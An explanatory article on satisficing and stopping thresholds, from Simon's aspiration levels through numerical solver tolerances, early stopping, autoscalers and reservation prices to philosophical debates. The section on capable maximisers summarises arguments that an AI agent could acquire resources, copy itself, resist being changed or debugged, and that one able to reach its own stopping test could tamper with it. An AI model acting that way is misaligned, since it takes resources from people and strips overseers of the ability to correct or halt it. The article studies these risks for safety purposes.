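# Satisficing and stopping thresholds: programs that halt at good enough, and whether advanced AI could

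## What it means for a program to stop at good enough

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. The American social scientist Herbert Simon described it in 1955 and named it a year later. He had people and business firms in mind, but most computer programs work similarly, running until a result is good enough or until the time or money runs out. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have taken up the idea to ask whether a system that is very good at pursuing a goal could also have a point at which it has done enough and stops.

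### Simon's alternative to finding the best

Economists of Simon's day usually described a rational chooser as someone who knows the options, can work out what each one leads to, ranks the results consistently and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that nobody had evidence of people doing these computations in any complex choice. In chess, for example, there are about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways to play the next sixteen moves (eight by each player) from a position in the middle of a game. Simon tried two such positions himself. He looked for a clearly won position, then checked whether some move would lead there whatever the opponent did, and needed fewer than 100 lines of play. A player who works this way looks for a good move and doesn't find out whether it is the best one.

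The method needs a standard and a search. Simon called the standard an "aspiration level", a term from psychology. It means the same as "threshold", the value a result must reach to count as good enough. He later gave his clearest definition in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), which describes a decision-maker who forms an idea of how good an alternative to look for, then ends the search by taking the first one that meets that level. The word "satisficing" does not occur in the 1955 paper. *Satisficing*, a survey of six decades of research by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), traces it to a 1956 follow-up article about an organism with very limited mental powers that uses such a strategy to stay alive. The survey adds that Simon came to prefer "best so far" to "good enough" as a summary. The two summaries are consistent if the standard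 has not moved, because every earlier option fell short of it and the accepted one is therefore the best so far.

Simon's other example was the sale of a house. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable, so any offer above that is satisfactory and any offer below it is not. An obvious objection is that this standard treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though a sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that extra money may matter less as the sum grows, in which case a plain division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory comes close to what the seller cares about. Both replies are fair for the situations they describe, but they don't apply to a seller who has both offers in hand and a use for the extra $9,000.

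It is also possible that no option meets the standard, and then the search has no natural end. Simon proposed that the standard should rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. In the procedure Artinger and colleagues describe, the searcher sets a level and stops at the first option that meets it. If none turns up within a fixed period, the searcher changes the level by some amount and searches again. The searcher can instead keep the level and search more widely for new options, and Simon called an organism more persistent the more it relied on this approach.

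In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) simulated a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options whose reward rates are unknown. For each option, their rule subtracts a fixed aspiration level from the average reward so far and multiplies the result by that option's share of past trials. The program picks the option with the highest product. Once an option's average exceeds the aspiration level, the program stops exploring but does not halt, and it keeps choosing options whose averages exceed the level. While no average exceeds the level, every product is negative, and the rule favours the options with the fewest trials because a small share shrinks the shortfall. If the level is higher than any option can deliver, the program keeps exploring indefinitely. Letting the program adjust the level from the evidence reduced its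 losses.

In Simon's account, people satisfice because they lack the knowledge and computing power to do anything else. He expected decision theorists' advice to change as computers grew more powerful. An AI system that could easily find a much better plan would not have this reason to settle for a good enough one, so its designers would have to build in another.

### Objectives and maximisers

Some vocabulary makes the rest easier to state. An objective, or utility function, is a function that scores outcomes, with a higher number for a better one. Search is the work of coming up with options and examining them, whether that means waiting for the next buyer or running through chess moves in one's head. A choice usually has several possible outcomes, so a decision-maker also needs a way to score the choice itself. The standard way is expected utility: take each possible outcome of an action,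 multiply its score by its probability, and add up the results. In symbols,

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s),

where a is the action, s runs over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of s if the agent does a, and V(s) is the score of s. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions in the light of their outcomes. A maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility it can find.

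Suppose one buyer makes a firm offer of $16,000 for the house. Another offers $25,000, but there is only a 0.7 chance that the sale goes through, and a failed sale brings in nothing. If the objective is money, the firm offer is worth $16,000 and the risky one has an expected value of 0.7 × $25,000 = $17,500, so a maximiser takes the risky one. If the objective instead scores any price of at least $15,000 as 1 and anything less as 0, the firm offer scores 1 and the risky one has an expected score of 0.7, so the maximiser takes the firm offer.

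The seller in the second case looks like a satisficer but is still a maximiser, with a different objective. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, expected utility is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure), which equals the probability of success. An agent with this objective therefore does whatever makes success most likely. Artinger and colleagues cite a 1968 economic model with the same structure, in which a decision-maker minimises the probability of bankruptcy. They classify it as satisficing because many economists use the word that way, but they note that it lacks the element of search.

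This double use of the word causes much confusion. Simon's paper contains both the two-valued score and the rule of taking the first satisfactory option, but the two are separable. If a designer keeps the score and drops the rule, the agent searches for the surest route to success. The two-valued score is the simplest capped objective, meaning one that gives no further score once the agent has reached a set result. If the designer keeps the rule, the agent stops searching once an option passes.

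Simon compared the difference between satisficing and optimizing to one in linear programming, a method of planning under constraints such as a limited workforce or supply of steel. Checking that a plan stays within the limits is a different computation from finding the best plan within them. A threshold replaces the goal of making the pay-off as high as possible with one more limit to check, that the pay-off is at least a set amount, so there is no need to find out whether a better plan exists.

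### Why a capable maximiser might keep going

The worry about maximisers in AI starts from the fact that money, energy, computing power and time are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose an agent scores plans by expected utility and can think of plans that begin by acquiring more of these resources. Whenever having the extra resources would raise the expected score by more than acquiring them would lower it, such a plan scores higher, and a maximiser picks it. The agent doesn't need to be greedy or ambitious. The same reasoning applies again after each acquisition, as long as more resources would still raise the score.

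Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave the argument its best-known form. He argued that even a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version on his Self-Aware Systems website, explains why. The robot needs computation to choose its moves and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting both. It might also make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing any one mattered less. The 2008 paper also describes drives to protect the machine from harm and its objective from being changed.

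Soares and Fallenstein (2014) concluded that if "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources", a system much more capable than people has an incentive, by default, to take resources that people are now using and to resist attempts to change or debug it. Their paper, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

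These arguments concern what an idealised agent would have reason to do, and none describes a machine that did it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post on a Utrecht University site, calls them fantasies in its title. The arguments apply to a system only to the extent that it resembles the ideal. It has to choose by expected score, consider a range of plans wide enough to include acquiring things, and be able to carry those plans out. A thermostat meets none of these conditions. "Nearly all goals" also allows exceptions, such as the goal of using as little as possible.

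Still, if the argument holds for some future system, an objective with no upper limit looks like a poor choice. The natural fix is to define when the system has done enough, and there are several ways to do that.

### Filling a vessel, three ways

A machine has the job of filling a vessel with water. Each of the following programs could be described as "stop when it is full".

Version (a) pours until a sensor gives the right reading:

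```
while level_sensor() is not "full":
    pour a little water
halt
```

Version (b) compares plans and picks the one most likely to succeed:

```
for each plan in possible_plans:
    score[plan] = probability(vessel is full, given plan)
carry out the plan with the highest score
```

Version (c) takes any plan that is likely enough to succeed:

```
for each plan in possible_plans:
    if probability(vessel is full, given plan) >= 0.95:
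        stop searching
        carry out this plan
```

In version (a), the sensor reading is a stopping rule, which is a test that ends a search or a loop and is separate from whatever is being scored. This program has no score. When the sensor reads "full", the program moves on to its last line, which the programmer wrote to stop it, and halts. If somebody tips the vessel over a minute later, the program does not refill it. The program does not compare ways of getting water and cannot consider buying a second hose. Ordinary software has many loops like this one, although a numerical program will more often check whether its answer has stopped changing.

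Version (b) has no such line. It is the maximiser with a score of 1 for a full vessel and 0 for anything else, so its score for a plan is the probability of "full". The loop over plans ends, but that only ends the planning. A plan covers everything the agent will do, including what it does once the vessel looks full. "Pour ten litres, then do nothing" is one plan, and "pour ten litres, then keep measuring" is another. The agent stops acting only if the plan it rates most likely to succeed includes stopping, and the probability of success can nearly always go a little higher.

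Version (c) is closest to Simon's rule. His was stricter because every possible outcome of an option had to be satisfactory, and few plans in an uncertain world would pass. A threshold of 0.95 accepts plans that will probably work. Suppose pouring by eye has a 0.90 chance of filling the vessel, pouring while watching the sensor has a 0.97 chance, and watching the sensor and then checking with a dipstick has a 0.99 chance. Version (b) picks the plan with the dipstick. Version (c) rejects pouring by eye and takes whichever of the other two it finds first.

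In version (c), the machine stops searching when it accepts a plan. How long it then acts depends on that plan, and the rule does not determine which plan it will accept. Simon noticed the same problem in chess. If several moves lead to a forced win, nobody can predict which one the player will choose without knowing the order in which the player considers them. This problem doesn't arise in a house sale, because the buyers arrive in an order of their own. A planning agent's choice, like the chess player's, depends on the order in which it considers its options, and a wildly extravagant plan can meet the 0.95 threshold as easily as a modest one.

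A designer can give any of these programs a budget, which is a fixed limit on steps, time, money or computation that ends the work whatever the result. If version (a) has a budget of ten litres of water, its loop ends when the sensor reads "full" or when the ten litres are gone. In versions (b) and (c), a budget can limit planning or action. If planning is limited to, say, a thousand plans, version (b) carries out the best plan it has found by then, while version (c) may end up with no plan. A limit on action, such as a timer that cuts the power to the pump after ten minutes, ends the pouring even if the vessel is half empty. The timer needs no estimate of how full the vessel is, and it works whatever the agent's objective, provided that the agent's plan does not include interfering with the timer.

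## Writing the stopping test in ordinary software

The machine in version (a) can halt on a sensor reading because its designer knew what a full vessel looks like. Most numerical programs have no such target. A program that fits a curve to data starts without a figure for how good the best fit is, so its stopping test has to use quantities it can compute along the way, such as the slope of a function or the size of the last improvement.

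### Small gradients and small changes

The function x²/2 has its lowest value at x = 0. Suppose a program has to find that point from a start at x = 10 and uses gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the slope of the function at the current point, multiplies it by a fixed number (the step size) and subtracts the result from x. For x²/2 the slope at any point is x itself. The slope is zero at the bottom, so a small gradient suggests that the program has nearly arrived:

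```
x = 10
repeat:
    gradient = x
    if |gradient| < 0.01:
        halt
    x = x - 0.1 * gradient
```

Each step multiplies x by 0.9, so after k steps x = 10 × 0.9<sup>k</sup>. The gradient falls below 0.01 after 66 steps and below 0.0001 after 110, so in this easy case a hundredfold gain in accuracy takes only two-thirds more steps.

SciPy, a numerical library for Python, uses the same test in its more sophisticated minimisers. According to the manual page for one of them, *minimize(method=’BFGS’)*, a run is successful if the gradient, which has one slope for each variable, ends up smaller than a tolerance named `gtol`. An older release of the manual describes L-BFGS-B, which also handles upper and lower limits on the variables. It adjusts the slopes for those limits, then compares the steepest one with `gtol`, which is 0.00001 by default.

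Programs that solve equations use a similar test. To solve x² = 2, a program can put its current guess into the equation and subtract the right side from the left. The result is called the residual. A guess of 1.41 gives a residual of about −0.012. The program halts once the residual is close enough to zero.

A small gradient doesn't always mean that the minimum is near. If x²/2 is a cost in dollars and someone records it in units of $10,000 instead, the minimum stays at the same x but every slope shrinks by a factor of 10,000. The gradient at x = 10 is then 0.001, and the test passes before the program takes a step. The slope is also zero at minima that aren't the lowest, which is why SciPy's manual describes many of these routines as finding only a "local minimum".

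Another common test halts the program when its answer has stopped changing, for example when a step moves x by less than 0.01. This can go badly wrong:

| Test | Step size | Steps taken | x at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient below 0.01 | 0.1 | 66 | 0.0096 |
| Gradient below 0.0001 | 0.1 | 110 | 0.00009 |
| Change in x below 0.01 | 0.1 | 45 | 0.087 |
| Change in x below 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1 | 9.995 |
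| Gradient below 0.01 | 0.0005 | 13,813 | 0.009995 |

With a step size of 0.0005, the program moves x from 10 to 9.995 and halts because the change, 0.005, is below the threshold of 0.01. Numerical analysts call this false convergence. In gradient descent, the change in x equals the step size times the gradient, so a threshold of 0.01 on the change is equivalent to a threshold of 0.1 on the gradient when the step size is 0.1, and a threshold of 20 when the step size is 0.0005. The gradient at the start is only 10, so the test passes on the first step. The test can't distinguish a program that has converged from one taking tiny steps.

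Programmers can also test for a small change in the function's value. The formula in SciPy's manual for L-BFGS-B is

(f<sub>k</sub> − f<sub>k+1</sub>) / max(|f<sub>k</sub>|, |f<sub>k+1</sub>|, 1) ≤ `ftol`,

where f<sub>k</sub> is the value after k steps. While the values are large, the formula measures the improvement as a fraction of the value, so changing the units makes little difference. The 1 keeps the program from dividing by almost nothing when the values get close to zero. With a tolerance of 10<sup>−8</sup> and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on x²/2 would pass this test after 100 steps. The step size of 0.0005 doesn't fool it, because the first step improves the value by about 0.1 per cent. A step size of a billionth would.

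SciPy's curve-fitting routine, *least_squares*, combines all of these. It has one tolerance for the change in the function, another for the change in the variables and a third for the gradient, each with a default of 10<sup>−8</sup>. The run ends when any one of them is met. The routine's source code, *Generic interface for least-squares minimization*, has a different exit message for each test, so a user whose run ended on a small change in the variables can check whether the gradient is small too.

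### A proven gap to the best possible answer

Some programs can prove how much room for improvement is left. The main examples are mixed-integer solvers, which plan things like delivery rounds and factory shifts, where some quantities have to be whole numbers. Suppose a firm has to move 23 pallets in vans that hold five each and cost $200 a trip. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and gets 4.6 vans, at $920. Dropping a requirement can never make the cheapest plan more expensive, so no plan that uses whole vans can cost less than $920. The solver has also found a plan that uses five vans and costs $1,000.

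Gurobi's *MIPGap*, a manual page for a commercial solver, defines the distance between two such figures as

gap = |z<sub>P</sub> − z<sub>D</sub>| / |z<sub>P</sub>|,

where z<sub>P</sub> is the cost of the best solution so far and z<sub>D</sub> is the proven lower bound. In the example, the gap is 80/1,000, or 8 per cent. To close it, the solver can split the plans into those with at most four vans and those with at least five. Four vans carry only 20 pallets, so no plan with four or fewer will do, and any plan with five or more costs at least $1,000. The lower bound rises to $1,000, the gap is zero and the solver halts. It ends with the same plan it had before the split, and the extra work went into proving that nothing cheaper exists.

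Gurobi halts by default when the relative gap is below 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent. FICO's Xpress solver uses the same default, and so does the open-source solver HiGHS, according to ERGO-Code's *List of options*. HiGHS also has a tolerance for the plain difference between the two bounds, which is 10<sup>−6</sup> by default. This test is useful when the best cost is close to zero, because the relative gap divides by that cost.

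According to Gurobi's support page *What is the MIPGap*, the threshold is only an upper limit on the final gap, so accepting a gap doesn't necessarily mean missing a cheaper plan. The gap tends to fall in jumps, and the solver often stops with a smaller gap than the threshold allows. In the van example, a solver with a threshold of 5 per cent would go straight from a gap of 8 per cent to zero. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it would stop before the split, and the plan would still be the best one, although the user wouldn't have a proof of that.

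Simon's house seller accepts an offer of at least $15,000 without knowing what the best offer would have been. A solver's threshold limits how far its answer can fall short of the best possible one, even when the best answer is unknown. This guarantee is stronger, but it requires a bound on the best possible result, which few problems outside mathematics provide.

### No improvement on held-out data

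Training a neural network adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its error on a set of examples. After a while the network may pick up accidents of those examples, a problem called overfitting. Its error on new examples then rises, even though its error on the training examples can keep falling. To catch this, programmers hold some examples back, measure the error on them from time to time (the validation error) and end the training when that error stops falling, a technique known as early stopping.

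The simplest form of early stopping ends training the first time the validation error goes up. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows why this is too soon. The validation error of one network, trained to classify types of glass, dipped 16 times before severe overfitting began around epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). The lowest dip came at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep dip, which came at epoch 45, would have given an error about 1 per cent higher, but in about a seventh of the time it would take to run to epoch 400 to be sure of finding the lowest.

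Prechelt compared several more careful rules. One uses what he called the generalisation loss,

GL(t) = 100 × (E<sub>va</sub>(t) / E<sub>opt</sub>(t) − 1),

where E<sub>va</sub>(t) is the validation error after epoch t and E<sub>opt</sub>(t) is the lowest one so far. The result is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the best. If the best error was 9.4 and the current one is 9.6, the loss is about 2.1 per cent, and a rule with a threshold of 2 per cent ends the training. A more tolerant rule divides this loss by a measure of how fast the training error is still falling, on the theory that a network making rapid progress may recover. Another rule ignores the size of any increase and stops when the validation error has gone up at several checks in a row, with five epochs between checks.

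He tried 14 versions of these rules on 1,296 training runs covering 12 problems. On average, the slower rules reduced the error on new examples by about 4 per cent and took about four times as long. The fastest rules matched the best result of the run in about 60 per cent of cases, and the slowest in about 80 per cent. His networks were tiny, with at most 32 units in a hidden layer, and he used one training algorithm, so these percentages may not apply to modern systems. The trade-off probably still applies, because training that runs longer passes through more of the dips.

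Current software mostly uses a version of the last rule. `EarlyStopping` in Keras, a popular neural network library, has a setting called `patience`, the number of epochs without improvement after which training ends. Suppose the validation error over eight epochs is 0.50, 0.42, 0.40, 0.41, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.43. With a patience of 1, training ends after the fourth epoch and never reaches 0.39. With a patience of 3, it ends after the eighth. The user then gets the weights from the eighth epoch, with an error of 0.43, unless the programmer has turned on `restore_best_weights`, which is off by default. Another setting, `min_delta`, is the smallest change that counts as an improvement. Its default is zero, so even a tiny improvement restarts the count.

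### Making sure that the program ends

None of Prechelt's rules guarantees that training will end, because a validation error that kept drifting slowly downwards would never trigger them. He therefore added two conditions, ending a run when his measure of training progress became very small or after 3,000 epochs. Applying the 14 rules to 1,296 runs gave 18,144 results, of which 270 (1.5 per cent) came from the 3,000-epoch limit.

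Gradient descent can also run for ever. With a step size of 2, the program for x²/2 moves x from 10 to −10 and back, over and over. The gradient and the change in x never shrink in size, so a test that waits for either to become small will never end the loop.

To prove that a loop ends, a programmer looks for a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others is a classic example. The program divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, then divides the smaller number by that remainder, and continues until the remainder is zero. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0. Each remainder is a non-negative whole number smaller than the one before, so the remainder must eventually reach zero.

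It matters that these are whole numbers. In gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, x also falls at every step and never becomes negative, but in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero, so a program that halts only when x = 0 would run forever. If the program halts when the gradient is below 0.01, the proof can use the number of remaining steps, which starts at 66 and falls by one each time.

A proof of this kind depends on its assumptions. The loop that fills the vessel ends if every pour raises the water level by at least some fixed amount. If the vessel leaks as fast as the machine pours, that assumption is false, and the machine keeps pouring. Computer scientists have also proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. The usual precaution is to limit the number of steps. The number of steps left then falls each time and can't go below zero, so the loop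 ends, provided that each step finishes. But the limit doesn't guarantee a good result. A limit of 1,000 steps ends the program that jumps between 10 and −10, but leaves it as far from the minimum as when it began.

Software makers distinguish between stopping because a solution is good enough and stopping because a limit has been reached. Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* lists limits on time, work and the number of solutions under one heading and tolerances such as the gap under another. FICO's solver declares the final solution optimal when it reaches its gap threshold, but not when it runs out of time. SciPy's curve-fitting code has a separate message for a run that reaches its limit on function evaluations. For HiGHS, ERGO-Code gives an infinite default time limit, so a user who changes nothing relies on the solver closing the gap. That could take centuries on a hard problem, even if the number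 of plans is finite and the solver is certain to finish.

Limiting the number of solutions is also a simple way to write Simon's rule. If a user adds the requirement that a delivery plan cost no more than $1,100 and sets the solver to stop at one solution, the solver returns the first plan it finds that meets every requirement.

### Programs that go idle without ending

A thermostat turns the heating off when a room is warm enough, but it keeps reading the temperature for as long as it has power. If it turned the heater on whenever the room was below 20°C and off whenever it was above, the heater would keep switching as the temperature wobbled around 20°C. Most thermostats avoid this by using two thresholds. The heater might come on at 19°C and go off at 21°C, and between those temperatures it stays on or off as it was before. At 20°C, the heater can be on or off, depending on whether the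 room has been warming up or cooling down. Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

Large computer systems work in a similar way. Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many machines, has an autoscaler that adds copies of a program when it is busy and removes them when it is quiet. By default it checks every 15 seconds. The manual, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, gives the formula

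desired copies = ⌈current copies × (measured load / target load)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The autoscaler does nothing if the ratio of measured load to target load is within 0.1 of 1. Suppose the target is 50 per cent of a processor's capacity and four copies are running at 54 per cent. The ratio is 1.08. The formula alone would give 4.32, which rounds up to five copies, but the ratio is within the tolerance and the number stays at four. At 60 per cent the ratio is 1.2, and the autoscaler goes to five copies. If the total amount of work stays the same, each copy then runs at 48 per cent, the ratio is 0.96, and the autoscaler leaves things alone until the load changes again.

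In a larger system, the same tolerance can leave more copies missing or unneeded. Kubernetes' *KEP-4951*, a proposal to make the tolerance adjustable, gives the example of a program with 100 copies and a ratio of 1.07. The formula gives 107 copies, but with the default tolerance the autoscaler adds none. More recent versions of Kubernetes let users set the tolerance for each program, with separate values for adding and removing copies.

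Even with a tolerance, a load that swings widely could make the autoscaler add and remove copies repeatedly, which engineers call flapping. To prevent this, the autoscaler adds copies quickly and removes them slowly. Before removing any, it uses the highest number of copies it has calculated in the past five minutes, so a brief lull has no effect. Users also set a maximum number of copies, which acts as a budget if the load keeps climbing.

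### A target that limits improvement

People who run software can also work to a threshold. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services available, aim to make each service "reliable enough, but no more reliable than it needs to be", according to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on the subject. A service with a target of 99.99 per cent that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet its target. The engineers treat the target as both a minimum and a maximum, so they want to beat it only slightly. Each further improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before, and someone whose smartphone works 99 per cent of the time won't notice the difference between a service that works 99.99 per cent of the time and one that works 99.999 per cent.

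The team puts this into practice with an error budget, the number of failures that the target allows in a quarter. If the target is 99.999 per cent, the error budget is 0.001 per cent of the quarter's requests, and a fault that makes 0.0002 per cent of them fail uses up a fifth of it. Developers put reliability at risk mainly by releasing new features, so they can keep doing so only while some of the budget is left. If failures use it all up, releases stop for a while and the team works on reliability. All failures count, even those from a network outage that the developers didn't cause.

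Google compares this on/off arrangement to "bang/bang" control, in which a device such as a thermostat switches fully on or off. Google says that slowing releases as the allowance runs low works better than waiting until it is gone. The team returns to the same target every quarter, whereas Simon's seller is finished after one good offer. If the team has allowance left, it has a reason to take more risks, and it would make little sense to spend months driving failures down to zero.

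### Why these programs halt

A mixed-integer solver can search through millions of combinations for the cheapest one and still halt when the gap is small enough, partly because the stopping rule lies outside the objective. The solver ranks plans by cost, so searching longer or closing the gap doesn't improve any plan's score. According to FICO, changing the gap threshold doesn't affect the path the solver takes before it stops. A looser threshold ends the same search earlier. Early stopping has a similar separation, since Prechelt adjusted the weights to reduce error on one set of examples and measured error on a held-out set to decide when to stop.

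The problem statement also fixes the options the program can choose from. Gradient descent on x²/2 chooses a number, and the delivery solver chooses how many vans to send. No number of vans represents buying a faster computer or extending the time limit, so however good the solver becomes at comparing plans, none of them will be a plan to keep the solver running.

An ordinary program also has no model of its own stopping rule and no way to act on it. The solver's calculations describe vans and pallets, not the line of code that compares the gap with 0.0001. Google's developers, by contrast, know about their error budget, and Google notes that a team having trouble launching new features may choose to loosen its target, which makes the budget larger. The arrangement works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. An AI agent that can run commands on the computer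 where its own stopping test runs is more like those developers than like the solver.

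## Choosing how good is good enough

Every stopping test needs a threshold that somebody has to choose. The program stops at a poor result if the threshold is too low, and wastes effort or never stops if it is too high. When the effort needed to check each new option is known, a short calculation gives the best threshold.

### A threshold from the cost of searching

Suppose a program draws options one at a time, and the value of each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each draw costs 0.02 in the same units. If the best option so far is worth z, another draw beats it with probability 1 − z, and the average improvement is then (1 − z)/2. The expected improvement is the product of the two, (1 − z)²/2. Another draw is worth making as long as this exceeds the cost, so the threshold is the value of z at which they are equal:

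(1 − z)²/2 = 0.02, which gives z = 0.8.

One draw in five lands above 0.8, so the search takes five draws on average and costs 0.10. The accepted option is worth 0.90 on average, which leaves 0.80. Other thresholds do worse:

| Threshold | Average number of draws | Average value accepted | Average cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
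| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

The net value of the best search equals its threshold, 0.80, because a searcher with an option worth exactly the threshold, z, is indifferent between keeping it and searching on. Searching on must therefore also be worth z.

Economists call this threshold the reservation price. In general, it is the z that solves

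c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of a draw, x is the value drawn and E stands for the average. The rule for identical sources of options was well known by the time Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended it to sources that differ. He imagined a row of closed boxes, each with its own opening cost, delay and range of possible rewards. The searcher calculates a reservation price for each box separately, opens the box with the highest one first, and stops when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every box that is still closed.

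This rule can lead to a surprising order. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 and an 80 per cent chance of saving nothing. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7. Yet the firm should develop omega first, because its reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. If omega fails, the firm can still turn to alpha, so only the chance of a very good result matters to the order, and a searcher who follows the rule tries long shots early.

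Weitzman's model also covers searches that are themselves dangerous. He noted that the discount for delay can instead stand for the chance that opening a box causes an accident, which ends the search and wipes out the reward. In the example with draws between 0 and 1, a 1 per cent chance of an accident at each draw lowers the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.76. If the draws cost nothing but the risk remains, the threshold is about 0.87, so the risk alone gives the searcher a reason to stop.

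### Two meanings of satisficing

A program that follows the reservation-price rule takes the first option above a threshold, as Simon's house seller does. It is also a maximiser, because no other search rule has a higher expected value after costs. Its threshold rises as the cost of each draw falls. If the cost falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.98 and the average search grows from five draws to 50. Each hundredfold fall in cost makes the search ten times longer. If draws are free and safe, no threshold below 1 is high enough, and the program never stops.

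People also use "satisficing" to mean not wanting more, even when more is free. Suppose a searcher has accepted an option worth 0.85 and someone offers a free swap for one worth 0.95. A searcher who stopped only because further searching wasn't worthwhile will take the swap, but one who is content with anything above 0.8 has no reason to.

A system that stops searching only because computation is expensive will search longer as computation gets cheaper. Someone who saw it stop early might wrongly conclude that it would always settle for a good enough result. Its designers could add a penalty for searching to its objective, but it would still be maximising. To build a system that doesn't try to improve on a good enough result, they would need a different kind of objective or a different way of choosing.

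### Is it reasonable to turn down something better?

Philosophers have argued over contentment of this kind since 1984, when Michael Slote and Philip Pettit debated it in a pair of papers on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are. Consequentialism usually requires people to bring about the best results they can. Slote suggested that good enough results might suffice, and that this was closer to common sense. In one of his examples, a hotel manager takes in a family whose car has broken down and gives them the first suitable cabin on her list, without looking for the best one.

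The manager seems to have done nothing wrong, but her case doesn't settle the matter, because reading the rest of the list would take time. Her choice would show contentment with less than the best only if she knew which cabin was best, could hand over its key just as easily, and picked another. Pettit thought this would be irrational, because the fact that one cabin is better is a reason to choose it, and she has no reason to choose the other.

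*Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka, 2014) distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". An outcome may be above an absolute level of goodness, or it may be reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. The house seller's $15,000 is an absolute level, while a solver's gap measures closeness to the best. If the best available option is worth 50, nothing meets an absolute standard of "at least 80", but an option worth 45 meets a comparative standard of "within 10 per cent of the best". If the best is worth 1,000, an option worth 80 meets the absolute standard, but the comparative standard requires at least 900. The comparative standard therefore rises as a system's abilities grow.

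In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, the best-known attack on satisficing in ethics, Bradley (2006) argues that every version of the theory permits an agent to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose that saving ten people is good enough, and that a lifeboat is about to pick up twelve. The theory permits an agent to turn the boat back after the tenth, although two people drown and nobody gains. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises whenever the boat would have exceeded it.

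Some defenders reply that the theory was meant only to keep morality from asking too much. They would allow an agent to fall short of the best only when doing better would require a personal sacrifice. Turning the boat back spares the agent no sacrifice, so this version seems to forbid it. Bradley concludes that appeals to sacrifice fail. He asks satisficers to show that their view is needed to solve some problem, and that it can solve it without permitting people to prevent good outcomes for no reason.

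Later defenders have tried to meet both demands. One proposal limits how much effort a person is obliged to make, but requires them to choose the best option within that limit. This deals with the lifeboat case, but it is still a form of maximising, and an agent with a great deal of energy and no fatigue would again be looking for the best option.

Another defence concerns choices that have no best option. If someone can name any number of happy days and receive that many, a larger number would always be better. No answer can satisfy a rule that requires the best option, and many philosophers think it reasonable to name some very large number and stop. Others reply that any choice would be irrational.

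Bradley's objection looks different to someone designing a machine, who may be willing to lose some benefit to get a system that doesn't keep pushing for more. That would be a reason to choose the worse option. But the lifeboat example still shows a danger, because a threshold on the outcome doesn't restrict how the agent reaches it, and an agent that is indifferent between ten survivors and twelve has no reason to leave the boat alone.

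### Thresholds that move

The standards Simon described change with experience. Lowering them after failures is useful when the searcher doesn't know what is available. Suppose the program starts with a threshold of 0.9, but every option it draws is between 0 and 0.7. With a fixed threshold, it will draw forever. If it lowers the threshold by 0.01 after each failure, the first 21 draws can't pass, but by the 31st, when the threshold is 0.60, the program is more likely than not to have accepted something. If the range had been known from the start, and each draw subtracted 0.02 from the final score, the best threshold would have been about 0.53, and the program would have needed four draws on average.

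A falling threshold ends the search but lets the program accept worse results. This is reasonable for someone selling a house, but not for someone choosing a bridge design, because a weak design is worse than none. The program's designer can set a minimum for the threshold and a limit on the search, after which the program reports that nothing passed.

Raising the threshold after success carries the opposite risk. Suppose the program again draws values from 0 to 1, and uses each value it accepts as the threshold for the next search. A typical success halves the distance between the threshold and 1, which doubles the average length of the next search. Over many searches the program behaves like a maximiser, even though it satisfices in each one. A designer who wants to limit the whole process has to cap the threshold too.

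Thresholds can also change for reasons other than success or failure. Under Weitzman's rule, the threshold falls during the search because the searcher opens the most promising boxes first. His proof assumes that the searcher already knows the range of rewards in each box. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) finds that reservation prices remain the best rule for many searchers who learn about the boxes as they open them. These searchers revise their thresholds based on evidence about what the remaining boxes may hold.

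### Learning which options are good enough

In many problems, trying an option once doesn't reveal its value. A radio choosing a channel, for example, may get a clear signal on a poor one by luck. This uncertainty makes bandit problems difficult. In a bandit problem, a program chooses repeatedly among options without knowing their average rewards. Researchers usually judge the program by its regret, which is the difference between the best option's average reward and the chosen option's, added up over all the choices.

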